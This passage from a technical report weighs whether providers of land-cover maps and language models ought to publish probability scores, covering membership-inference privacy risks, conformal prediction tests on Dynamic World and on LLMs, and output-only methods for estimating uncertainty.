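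A later method can be used to infer a model's numerical precision from 20 logprobs. Computers can store each logit in 32 bits or, to save memory and time, in 16. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only 65,536 values. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same number from all of them. If adding one number to all 20 logprobs produces only values that BF16 can represent, the original logits were almost certainly in BF16. By this test, GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

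Competitors gain little from knowing this. Customers may gain more, since they could notice a provider switching to a cheaper format without telling them.

### What scores reveal about the training data

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can work because models tend to give higher scores to records they were trained on. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on its HIV patients, and the classifier usually gives the true class 0.99 for those patients and 0.85 for similar people. Someone who already has a person's medical details could enter them, get a score of 0.99, and guess that the person is a patient there.

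In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) showed that the scores returned by commercial services can be used to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. They trained imitation models on data they controlled to learn how scores differ between training records and other records. On shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against a model built with Google's service and 74% against one built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

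Those accuracies can make the risk seem greater than it is, because the tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 are in the training data, and a test is right 94% of the time for members and non-members alike. It would flag 940 members and 5,940 others, so only about one in seven people flagged would be in the data. However, an attacker who can pick out even a few patients with near certainty does serious harm.

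Withholding scores doesn't stop attackers from inferring whether a record was in the training data. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues made many slight changes to an input and checked whether its label changed. Labels tend to be more stable for cases that the model trained on. The attack performed about as well as attacks that use scores, but it needed many requests per record instead of one. The defences that helped were strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, and differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence it. Both have to be applied during training and can reduce accuracy.

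Language models are harder to attack in this way because they train on so much text, most of it only once or a few times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that in most settings the attacks tested barely beat guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more computationally intensive attack, which trains many reference models for comparison. It clearly beat guessing but stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

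These membership inference attacks require the probability that the model assigns to text supplied by the attacker. Most current APIs that return logprobs do so only for text the model writes. OpenAI's API once returned them for the user's own text too, but the company removed that option in 2023, as Carlini and colleagues note. Membership inference is therefore a fairly weak objection to restoring the logprobs developers now want, which cover the model's answers.

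### Where the risks apply

Hardly any of this applies to Dynamic World. Its trained network and training tiles are public, so a rival can download the model instead of distilling a copy, and anyone can look up which places it was trained on. Even if the network were private, its scores would probably not reveal its hidden dimension. Language models' scores can reveal theirs because the models have far more tokens than hidden dimensions, whereas Dynamic World has only nine classes, almost certainly fewer than its number of hidden dimensions.

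A company that sells crop maps from a private network has more to lose from publishing scores. But if it publishes labels, a rival can already match them to free Sentinel-2 images, which gives it 100 million training examples per scene. Scores are valuable for distilling a language model because they reduce the number of requests needed, but that saving matters much less when labels are so plentiful. The scores would mainly help the rival with ambiguous pixels.

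Privacy could be a better reason for some map-makers to withhold scores. The US Forest Service keeps the exact coordinates of its forest inventory plots confidential, partly to protect landowners. If a model trained on those plots gave them unusually high scores, a published map of scores might help someone find them. Withholding scores would also protect more for a map than for an API, because nobody can submit altered inputs to a finished map and watch the labels change. It is unclear how well such an attack would work on a real map, but a provider could test it before release by comparing the scores at its training plots with those at similar places nearby.

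Medical classifiers carry the most serious privacy risk, since knowing that someone's record was in the training data can be enough to reveal a diagnosis. Their users are also among those who most need to know when an answer is doubtful. Training with differential privacy reduces the risk whether or not the provider releases scores. If the provider only hides the scores, an attacker can still work out whose records were used by sending more requests.

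Providers of closed language models have the strongest case for withholding the scores of hidden reasoning and scores over the whole vocabulary. Their case is much weaker for the top few scores of a short answer, such as the category of an insurance document. OpenAI seems to find the risk of releasing these top scores tolerable, since GPT-6 Sol still returns logprobs when reasoning is off and the Decisions API sells probabilities for fixed choices. A host that withholds the scores of an open-weight model protects nothing about the model, because the weights are already public.

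## Whether outsiders get reliable uncertainty from published scores

People who want providers to publish raw scores assume that users can calibrate them for their own area. People who prefer finished estimates doubt this, because the provider usually has far more labelled cases than any user. Tests on satellite maps and language models show that local calibration can beat calibration on a much larger general sample, but many users don't have enough local labels to do it well.

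### A random split of Google's own tiles

Singh and colleagues tried conformal prediction on the 409 expert-labelled tiles that Google released with Dynamic World's scores. They randomly assigned 80% of the tiles to calibration and 20% to testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. The prediction sets contained the true class for 89% of the test data and included an average of 2.5 of the nine classes.

The one-point shortfall could easily be chance. Each tile is about 5 kilometres across, and neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, so the 82 or so test tiles provide much less information than millions of independent pixels would. If coverage typically varied by 15 points from tile to tile, chance alone would often move the 82-tile average by about 1.7 points.

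The test shows that uncalibrated scores can produce prediction sets that contain the true label as often as claimed, for tiles like the ones used for calibration. Singh and colleagues add that users can apply the same thresholds to any Dynamic World scene, assuming that its scores are exchangeable with those of the calibration tiles. A random split can't check that assumption, because it draws both groups of tiles from the same sampling plan and labelling project, which makes them alike.

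There is also only about one tile for every 360,000 square kilometres of land, an area the size of Germany, so most users' districts contain none. Coverage in one district could be 70% without visibly changing the global figure.

The same team ran a stricter test on tree heights in Africa. They randomly assigned whole countries to training, calibration or testing, so no data from the test countries was used to train the model or set the threshold. The intervals contained 95.15% of the measured heights, against a target of 95%. This is encouraging for users in places that a provider never sampled, but the figure pools more than 31 million points, and coverage in some test countries could still be well below the target.

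### Independent labels from eight Brazilian states

In the most direct test of what a third party can do, *Local uncertainty maps for land-use/land-cover classification*, Valle, Leite and colleagues (2024) calibrated Dynamic World's published scores for 2018. They used labels that Google had no part in collecting, from MapBiomas, a project that maps land cover in Brazil. Three MapBiomas analysts had looked at satellite images of each sampled pixel and judged what covered it.

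Valle and colleagues compared two ways of calibrating the scores in each of eight states. One used 1,000 labelled points from the state, as a state agency might collect. The other used 10,000 points from all over Brazil, as a national map-maker might. Both aimed for 90% coverage within every class. The team tested both on 500 other points from the state and repeated the comparison 50 times with new random draws.

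Local calibration worked better than national calibration, though it used only a tenth of the data. Its prediction sets generally contained the true class about 90% of the time, for each class and in all eight states. The national thresholds did nearly as well in Mato Grosso but much worse in Minas Gerais and Bahia, where, for some classes, the prediction sets contained the true class too rarely or too often.

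No single threshold for the "built" score suits both Amazonas and Mato Grosso do Sul. In Amazonas, 90% of the points that the analysts called urban scored at least 0.69, while in Mato Grosso do Sul 90% scored at least 0.05. A high threshold leaves "built" out of many sets in Mato Grosso do Sul where it belongs, while a low one adds it to sets in Amazonas where it doesn't. The 0.05 figure may partly be due to chance, though, because the team had too few built-up points in Mato Grosso do Sul to include the class in a later test.

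The failure must arise because the scores for a given class differ between states. A different mix of land cover in each state can't explain it. The team set a separate threshold for each class, so having more forest or less pasture wouldn't by itself change coverage within a class. A larger national sample doesn't remove the difference in scores.

The sets were also small enough to be useful. Excluding the few empty sets, they contained an average of 1.7 of the six possible classes for forest and 2.6 for crops. In Rio Grande do Sul, sets for forest pixels averaged 1.05 classes. Sets for crops often included grass, so users who don't need to tell crops from grass can merge the two classes and get much smaller sets.

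The scores also revealed a fault that was not visible in the labels. In one heavily forested part of Amazonas, pixels with empty sets formed two long lines running north to south. Dynamic World had correctly labelled these pixels as trees, but their tree scores were oddly low. Valle and colleagues suspect a flaw in the satellite images or in how Google processed them.

This is good evidence for publishing scores, but the test conditions favored the method in two ways. Few state agencies have 1,000 labelled points. The team also used only the points on which all three analysts agreed, about 71% of the total. Analysts probably disagree most about ambiguous pixels, so coverage on the other 29% could be lower.

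### Failures that the average hides

Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases, which is called marginal coverage. Its prediction sets can leave out the correct label for every case of a rare class, such as pine, and still meet the coverage target.

Class-conditional coverage makes the promise separately for each class:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = k\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every class } k$$

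Users can get reliable coverage within each class by setting a separate threshold for each one. Valle and colleagues compared this with a single threshold, using 1,000 calibration points from each state. The single threshold gave the right overall coverage, but coverage was often too low for some classes and too high for others. With separate thresholds, coverage was close to 90% both overall and within each class.

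They measured this only for classes that made up at least 4% of a state's sample, or 20 of the 500 test points. They did not test rarer classes, which are often what a user is looking for.

The method also needs a sensible rule for classes with no labelled cases. The team had no crop labels in Amazonas and set the crop threshold to 1, which kept crops out of every set. The set for any crop field in the state would therefore leave out the correct class. The cautious choice is to include crops in every set until someone finds labelled examples.

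Prediction sets can be misleadingly small for images unlike anything in the training data, and separate thresholds don't fix this. Akhavan Attar and colleagues address the problem by rescaling each case's nonconformity scores according to how familiar the image seems from its logits. For one adaptive method on a 100-class photo set, this cut the average set at 95% coverage from 8.2 classes to 6.2, but it made no difference at 90%. Users can apply this method only if the provider publishes logits.

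### How many labels it takes

Coverage depends on which labelled cases the user happens to draw, and small samples vary more. With $n$ calibration cases, the variance of the coverage is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

With a 90% target, coverage typically misses by about 9 percentage points with 10 labeled examples, 3 points with 100, and 1 point with 1,000. Valle and colleagues calculate that with a 95% target and 785 labeled examples, coverage falls between 93% and 97% with a probability of 0.99. A 90% target needs about 1,500 examples for the same precision, because coverage varies more when the target is further from 100%.

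Class-conditional thresholds need 785 labels for each class, or 4,710 for six classes. If pines cover 4% of a district, a random sample would need nearly 20,000 points to include 785 from pines.

The user needs a sample of pines that doesn't depend on the map, or at least one that corrects for how the sites were chosen. Visiting only the places that the map labels as pine would save effort, but it would leave out the pines that the map missed, which tend to have low pine scores. The threshold would then be too high, and the sets would keep missing the same kinds of pines.

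Even a small local sample can beat a large general one, however. Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan (2023), in *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings*, studied models that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors. One of their experiments used data from 16 people and aimed for 95% coverage. These are the results for a random forest, a common type of classifier:

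| Calibration and test data | Coverage | Average activities in a set, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of everyone's data | 95.4% | 1.2 |
| Calibrated on other people, tested on a new person | 88.8% | 1.4 |
| Calibrated and tested on the new person | 96.3% | 2.0 |

The last row used only about 90 labelled examples per person on average, compared with roughly 1,100 in the row above. The random split did not reveal the problem. Local calibration fixed the coverage but made the sets larger, because the model was less accurate for people it hadn't trained on.

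### Labels from elsewhere

Users with too few labels can add some from neighbouring areas. Valle and colleagues tested how far away those labels can be, using Mato Grosso do Sul as the target. They added calibration points from a belt around the state, widened the belt in steps of 400 kilometres, and checked coverage inside the state at each step. Coverage for trees tended to worsen once the points came from more than 400 kilometres away. Coverage for grass held with points from up to about 1,200 kilometres away.

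A user can repeat this check with local test points. Valle and colleagues used 50 per class, but a user who needs to borrow labels probably won't have that many. The team therefore suggests a less demanding test, which is to compare the thresholds as the area grows. If a threshold changes sharply, the distant points probably aren't representative.

Nearby pixels also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making large maps, warns that this violates exchangeability and that coverage can be right on average but arbitrarily poor in particular places. If an agency draws both its calibration points and its test points at random from the whole district, average coverage for the district still holds, even when neighbouring pixels are alike. The agency has no such assurance if its staff label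 only what they can see from the road, or if it cares about a single valley.

Seasons can cause the same problem as distance. *Increasing the Thematic Resolution for Trees and Built Area* (2025) tracked Dynamic World's scores in a watershed in the eastern United States from 2015 to 2023. The average score for trees was between 0.2 and 0.3 in winter and between 0.4 and 0.5 in summer. An agency that set its threshold on July images would therefore leave trees out of too many sets in January. The agency can calibrate separately for each season, or average the scores over a year before calibrating.

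Over longer periods, changes in land use, climate or the atmosphere can make old thresholds unreliable. Singh and colleagues say users then have to recalibrate, which requires new labels.

### Labels that are wrong or don't match

Random labelling errors mostly make prediction sets larger than necessary. Suppose 4% of the calibration labels are wrong and nearly all of those have very low scores. A threshold that excludes the lowest-scoring 10% of labels then excludes nearly all the wrong ones but only about 6% of the correct ones. The prediction sets therefore contain the correct label close to 94% of the time, rather than the intended 90%.

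Consistent errors are worse. If analysts regularly label young crops as grass, the thresholds will fit the analysts' labels rather than what the farmer is growing. The user can't detect this from the calibration data, because the test labels contain the same mistake. Corrections for noisy labels exist, but they need a good estimate of how often annotators confuse each pair of classes.

A user's list of classes may also differ from the provider's. MapBiomas has classes for savanna, wetland and perennial crops that match no Dynamic World class well. Valle and colleagues merged them into a class called "other" and gave it the sum of Dynamic World's scores for shrub, flooded vegetation, bare ground, and snow and ice. They could do this only because Google publishes a probability for every class. But merging classes loses detail, so someone who studies savanna would learn little from a set that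 contains "other".

### Corrections and what they assume

Statisticians have several ways to adapt old calibration data to a new place. The best known gives each labelled case a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)}$$

The top of the fraction is how common inputs like $x_i$ are in the new place, and the bottom is how common they are in the calibration data. Suppose dry land makes up half the labelled pixels but 90% of the valley. Each dry pixel gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each wet one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a dry pixel counts nine times as much as a wet one in setting the threshold.

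Users can estimate these weights without labels from the valley by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. But the method assumes that an image has the same chance of showing crops, grass or forest in both places. If a shade of green usually means pasture in one state and savanna in another, no weighting of images will correct the sets.

A more general method lets users choose the weights, for example by giving nearby or recent cases more influence. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain that this method can't guarantee the full target coverage. The shortfall depends on how much the old and new data differ, which nobody can measure without labels for the new data.

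For maps, the 2026 guide suggests localised conformal prediction, which sets a threshold mainly from calibration cases similar to the one in question. It keeps the overall guarantee and adds a local one under further assumptions. For quantities such as tree height, *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) instead uses the errors at labelled sites to predict part of the error at a new site, which makes the intervals narrower. Coverage is exact if the user has correctly modelled how errors at different sites vary together and if the errors follow a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. Conformal prediction is attractive mainly because it needs few assumptions, and these two are strong.

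### Conformal tests on language models

A multiple-choice question gives a language model a fixed list of answers, so an outsider can treat the model's probabilities for the option letters as class probabilities. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) did this with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic questions.

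The raw scores were far too confident. On the English questions, Qwen gave 69% of its answers a probability above 0.99, but only 66% of those answers were right. Conformal prediction still came within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 settings, which combined the two models, two languages, three target levels, and raw or recalibrated scores.

Qwen's overconfident mistakes account for about 24% of all the English questions, and in each of them the right answer had a probability below 0.01. A set that covers 90% of right answers therefore has to include options that the model scored at under 1%, and the thresholds moved far enough to admit them.

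These sets were reliable but often not very informative. At 90% coverage with raw scores, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options in English and 77% in Arabic. Jais got only 31% of the Arabic questions right, and its sets contained 87% of the options. Picking 90% of the options at random would also have given 90% coverage.

The scores still helped show which answers to trust. Qwen was wrong on 44% of the English questions overall, but on only 10% of the questions in the fifth where its top option led by the widest margin. Both models are small, and a more accurate one would generally produce smaller sets.

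### When the questions change

A developer may calibrate on tidy exam questions and then face users who phrase things differently. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calibrated on original questions and tested on reworded versions with the same meaning. Each question had six options, and the target was 90%. These results use the negative logarithm of each option's raw probability as its nonconformity score:

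| Model and task | Coverage, original wording | Coverage, reworded | Average options in a set, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 89.8% | 90.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reading comprehension | 90.5% | 88.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, common sense | 89.8% | 89.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, choosing a reply in a dialogue | 90.9% | 91.4% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, summarising documents | 89.5% | 88.7% | 2.6 |
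| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 89.0% | 86.5% | 2.6 |
| Phi-3-small, general knowledge | 90.0% | 87.2% | 5.6 |

Rewording lowered coverage by less than 3 points in every case, and on two tasks coverage rose slightly. Most developers could live with that.

The study also has an unintended implication for how to publish scores. Besides the logarithm, Xin and colleagues tried the usual nonconformity score, one minus the probability. Both rank the options in the same order, so they should give identical sets. But on the dialogue task, sets from the usual score averaged 5.7 options with 99% coverage, while those from the logarithm averaged 3.4 options with 91% coverage.

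The most likely cause is rounding. If an option has a probability of one in a billion, a computer using a common 32-bit format stores one minus that number as exactly 1. Many unlikely options then get the same score, even though their logprobs differ, and the threshold includes all of them. A provider that rounds its probabilities to two decimal places could cause the same problem in an overconfident model's scores.

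Changing the subject of the questions does more harm than rewording them. Lin and colleagues tested standard conformal prediction on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and found that its answer sets included the right answer too rarely when the calibration questions came from different subjects. Their correction gives more weight to calibration questions that are closer in meaning to the new ones. It needs examples of the new questions but not their answers. It still assumes that similar questions are about equally hard for the model, which may not be true in a new subject.

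*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested a model that chooses among listed options, with a coverage target of 90%. The researchers calibrated it on questions about topics, then moved it to a task with different answer labels, where they expected coverage to stay within 2 points of the target. With 12 options, coverage fell to 84.1% for the fine-tuned version of the model and rose to 98.6% for the base version, whose prediction sets held almost half the options.

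Recalibrating on 60 examples from the new task brought coverage to 87.5% and 92.1%. With that few labels, coverage typically misses its target by nearly 4 points, so both results are about as good as anyone could expect.

Access to the model's weights would help outsiders more than scores do. Xin and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the right option, then tested them on reworded questions. A classifier given only the option probabilities produced prediction sets averaging 2.2 options, while one given the model's internal state produced sets averaging 1.4 options at about the same coverage.

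Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, found a similar advantage when they calibrated on one exam subject and tested on another. Compared with a method based on the model's outputs, adding internal signals cut the share of missed answers from 14.4% to 11.9% and made the sets smaller. Users of closed models can't get these signals, even from a provider that publishes every logprob.

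### Users with many, few or no local labels

A user with about 1,500 randomly chosen local labels can keep overall coverage within 2 percentage points of 90% almost every time, and can set separate thresholds for the common classes. For this user, raw scores are better than prediction sets the provider calibrated on a national or global sample. The Brazilian results suggest that 1,000 labels are often enough to make raw scores the better option.

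With 50 to a few hundred labels, a single overall threshold is usually the best choice, though it will probably be off by several points. Separate thresholds are realistic only for classes the user has deliberately sampled.

Users can also check the provider's thresholds with a small sample. If the provider's sets have 90% coverage, they should miss the true class in about 6 of 60 local cases. If they miss 15, the user can be fairly sure that the thresholds don't suit the area. To check several thresholds or replace a bad one, the user needs the scores as well as the labels.

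Users without local labels can see which classes have similar scores at a pixel and send the least certain cases to an expert first. They can also apply the provider's thresholds, perhaps with weights based on unlabelled local images. But they can't check the coverage of the resulting prediction sets, so raw scores give them no more assurance than finished sets would, and finished sets are easier to use. National thresholds worked nearly as well as local ones in Mato Grosso but failed badly in Bahia, and a user in either state would have needed local labels to know which result to expect.

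## What outsiders can do without the scores

Publishing scores matters much less if outsiders can measure uncertainty just as well from a provider's answers. A map's labels allow only a crude measure, but users of a language model can do much better because they can ask it the same question again. Most of the methods require extra requests or extra labelled cases.

### A map with only labels

Suppose a provider publishes only labels, and an agency visits 200 randomly chosen pixels labelled "crops". It finds crops at 140 of them, shrub at 44 and grass at 16.

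The agency can still use conformal prediction. It first uses separate data to rank the classes by how often each is the true class when the label is "crops", which puts crops first, shrub second and grass third. It then gives each of the 200 pixels the rank of its true class, which produces 140 ones, 44 twos and 16 threes. For 90% coverage, it takes the 181st rank in ascending order, because 201 × 0.9 rounds up to 181. That rank is two, so the prediction set is {crops, shrub}, which contains the true class at 184 of the 200 pixels, or 92%.

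The coverage is fine, but every pixel labelled "crops" gets the same set. Now suppose the provider also publishes scores, and they divide the same 200 pixels like this:

| Pixels labelled "crops" | Crops | Shrub | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 with the highest crop scores | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| The other 100 | 43 | 41 | 16 |

The agency could give the first group the set {crops} and the second {crops, shrub}. The sets would still contain the true class at 181 pixels, just over 90%. Half the pixels would now have a single label, and the agency would know to inspect the other half.

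Outsiders could recover some of the information about uncertainty without the scores, for instance by separating pixels inside a large block of crops from isolated ones. But they would need enough labelled pixels in each group, and they can't get a second prediction from a finished map.

### Asking again and counting the answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence with the simplest method that needs only the model's outputs. They sampled several answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took each group's share of the samples as the model's confidence in that answer.

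Grouping answers by meaning is the hard part with free text. One approach uses a small separate model to classify whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Another approach, which takes less computation, turns each answer into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 output-only methods on four models, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On open-ended questions, the better methods that checked whether answers implied or contradicted each other averaged about 0.78, and those that measured how close answers were averaged about 0.77. The gap is small but makes sense,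 because two answers that differ only in a date are close together even though at most one can be right.

Semantic entropy uses all the groups, not just the largest:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the entropy is about 0.80. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0. This version needs only text, but *SIMBA UQ* (2025) notes that semantic entropy originally summed the token probabilities in each group, which an outsider can do only with logprobs. In Wang and Zhang's tests it averaged 0.76, slightly worse than several simpler measures of agreement.

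None of these methods can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. They also measure probability only coarsely. With five answers, a token with a probability of 0.97 will usually appear in all five, as will one with a probability of 0.9999, whereas logprobs show the difference immediately.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence. Wang and Zhang compared four ways of doing this, first with a single answer and then averaged over five. The figures below are averages over four models and three sets of open-ended questions.

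| What the model gives with its answer | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five answers | ECE, one answer | ECE, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a number | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Numbers for all candidates, adding up to 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| A phrase such as "I am not very sure" | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

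The third method comes from *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025). The model gives each candidate answer a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others. On open-ended questions, the model can also assign some probability to "none of the above".

The third method can help the developer who lost logprobs by switching to GPT-5 mini. With one answer per question, it ranked GPT-5 mini's answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on all three datasets. Averaging over more answers doesn't always help. On questions about a short passage, GPT-5 mini was right about 95% of the time, and its single stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.01. Averaging over five answers raised the ECE to 0.11, probably because a few stray answers lowered the confidence too much.

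Some of the best methods combine the model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers. One of them, DiNCo, also uses the model's stated confidence in alternative answers. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 that the answer is Lyon and 0.8 that it is Marseille, although only one can be right. DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.7, which lowers the confidence in Lyon to 0.53, and then averages the result with the share of repeated answers that agree.

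Wang and Zhang didn't include any score-based methods, so their results can't show what a user loses when a provider withholds logprobs. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared logprobs with stated confidence on the same answers. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and then rated their confidence in a separate step. The probabilities of the option letters predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Adding stated confidence to the logprobs hardly improved the prediction. On one of the question sets, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time.

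Kumaran then let each model either show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while logprobs predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a model's tendency to commit to its answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

These were questions with one-letter answers, which suit logprobs much better than free text does.

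### Prediction sets from repeated answers

In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) adapted conformal prediction to models that return only text. Conformal prediction needs only the order of the nonconformity scores, so a few dozen answers per question can be enough. They calculate that estimating each answer's probability by counting how often it appears would take 9,604 answers per question to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

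Counts from a few dozen answers often tie. Su and colleagues break the ties with two other measures:

$$N = -F + \lambda_1 H - \lambda_2 S$$

$F$ is the share of sampled answers that match the one being scored, $H$ is how scattered the answers to that question are, and $S$ is how similar the answer is to the most common one. A low $N$ means the answer looks trustworthy. The rest of the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, applied to the sampled answers. The user chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on a second set of labelled questions.

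Su and colleagues compared this with score-based methods on the same model, Llama-2-13B. The table gives the average number of answers in a set, so lower is better:

| Questions and target coverage | Without scores | With scores, standard method | With scores, Conformal Language Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 80% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA, 70% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| WebQuestions, 65% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
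| WebQuestions, 55% | 1.60 | 2.02 | 1.81 |

The output-only sets were smaller in every row except the third. Counting has an advantage on questions like these because it can treat "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as one answer. But the model is old, and the tuned weights may explain part of the difference.

The coverage targets are also low. The set can contain only answers the model has produced, so if the right answer never appears for 30% of the questions, no threshold can reach 90% coverage. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit on conformal methods that rely on sampling.

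Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, get around the limit by adding a label for "everything else". A set that includes it is always right, but it tells the user only that the answer could be anything. The aim is to use it as rarely as possible, which requires an estimate of how likely the model is to give an answer it hasn't given yet. Noorani and colleagues use the classical Good–Turing estimate:

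$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{N_1}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of answers so far and $N_1$ is the number of different answers that have appeared exactly once. In the example with seven answers of Paris, two of Lyon and one of Marseille, only Marseille has appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10. If all ten answers had been different, it would be 1.

A similar formula, $2N_2/t^2$, estimates how much one more answer would reduce that chance, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. The method stops repeating a question when the expected reduction is small, which leaves more queries for questions where it is large.

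On school mathematics problems, the method reached its 95% target and needed "everything else" in 16% of its sets. Conformal Language Modeling, the score-based method in the last column above, needed it in 70% with the same average number of answers per problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Conformal Language Modeling, which wasn't designed for the extra label, so Noorani and colleagues had to add it. Still, the 16% result shows that an outsider can get useful sets at high coverage from text alone.

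### "Black-box" methods that need scores

Researchers usually call a method "black-box" if it uses only a model's outputs, but some count logprobs as outputs. A developer whose provider returns only text therefore has to check whether a method's formulas use logprobs.

Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, describe their conformal method as "logit-free" and assume no access to the model's internal probabilities. They first define an uncertainty measure that compares the meanings of the sampled answers, and then replace it in practice with this one:

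$$U = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An outsider therefore needs more than plain text, or even the maximum of 20 logprobs per token that OpenAI's API returns. Xu and Lu tested the method only on open-weight models, where all the probabilities are available.

The results aren't very encouraging either. With a 90% coverage target, the sets contained close to nine of the ten sampled answers, about as many as random selection would need to reach that target. Before calibrating and testing, Xu and Lu also removed the questions for which none of the sampled answers was correct, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to such questions.

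Other methods can be used with or without logprobs. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of asking a model whether its own answer is true. The user can read only the text of the reply, or use logprobs to take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Logprobs can also make a stated confidence more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a decimal and reads the probabilities of all ten possible first digits. If the digits 8 and 6 each have a probability of one half, the confidence is the average of the midpoints 0.85 and 0.65, or 0.75. A user with only the text would see just one of the two digits.

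### Learning from past answers

A developer who has marked many of a model's answers as right or wrong can train a separate model to predict which new answers will be right. Mbacke and colleagues do this with a simple classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest. For each new question, they find the 20 most similar past questions and record how similar they are and how many the language model got right. The classifier combines this with the language model's stated confidence and, in the full version, with measures of agreement among 21 answers.

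These are the AUROC results for GPT-4.1:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Best agreement measure, 21 answers | Classifier, one answer | Classifier, 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, multiple choice | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions, from Google searches | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ, science multiple choice | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

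The full classifier ranked answers best on all four datasets. Across three sizes of GPT-4.1, it came first in 11 of 12 cases and was 0.004 behind in the other. It also did best with Llama 4 Maverick on the three datasets tested. But the gains are modest, and the cheaper version barely improves on stated confidence.

Agreement did poorly on the two multiple-choice sets, probably because a model often picks the same option all 21 times, whether it is right or wrong. Stated confidence did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. No single substitute was reliable everywhere, which is the main reason to use a classifier that can combine them.

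For calibration alone, a developer may not need the classifier. On three of the four datasets, rescaling GPT-4.1's stated confidence with a single temperature reduced the ECE to between 0.008 and 0.023, about as low as the full classifier's. On the fourth, SimpleQA, the ECE was 0.183 with rescaling and 0.040 with the classifier.

The method needs a lot of labelled answers. Mbacke and colleagues worked with 4,326 to 10,000 questions per dataset, whereas many third parties have a few hundred. Their main comparison leaves out the token probabilities that GPT-4.1's API returns, so it doesn't show how the classifier compares with them. A developer who has both could use the token probabilities as an input to the classifier.

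### Models that reason before they answer

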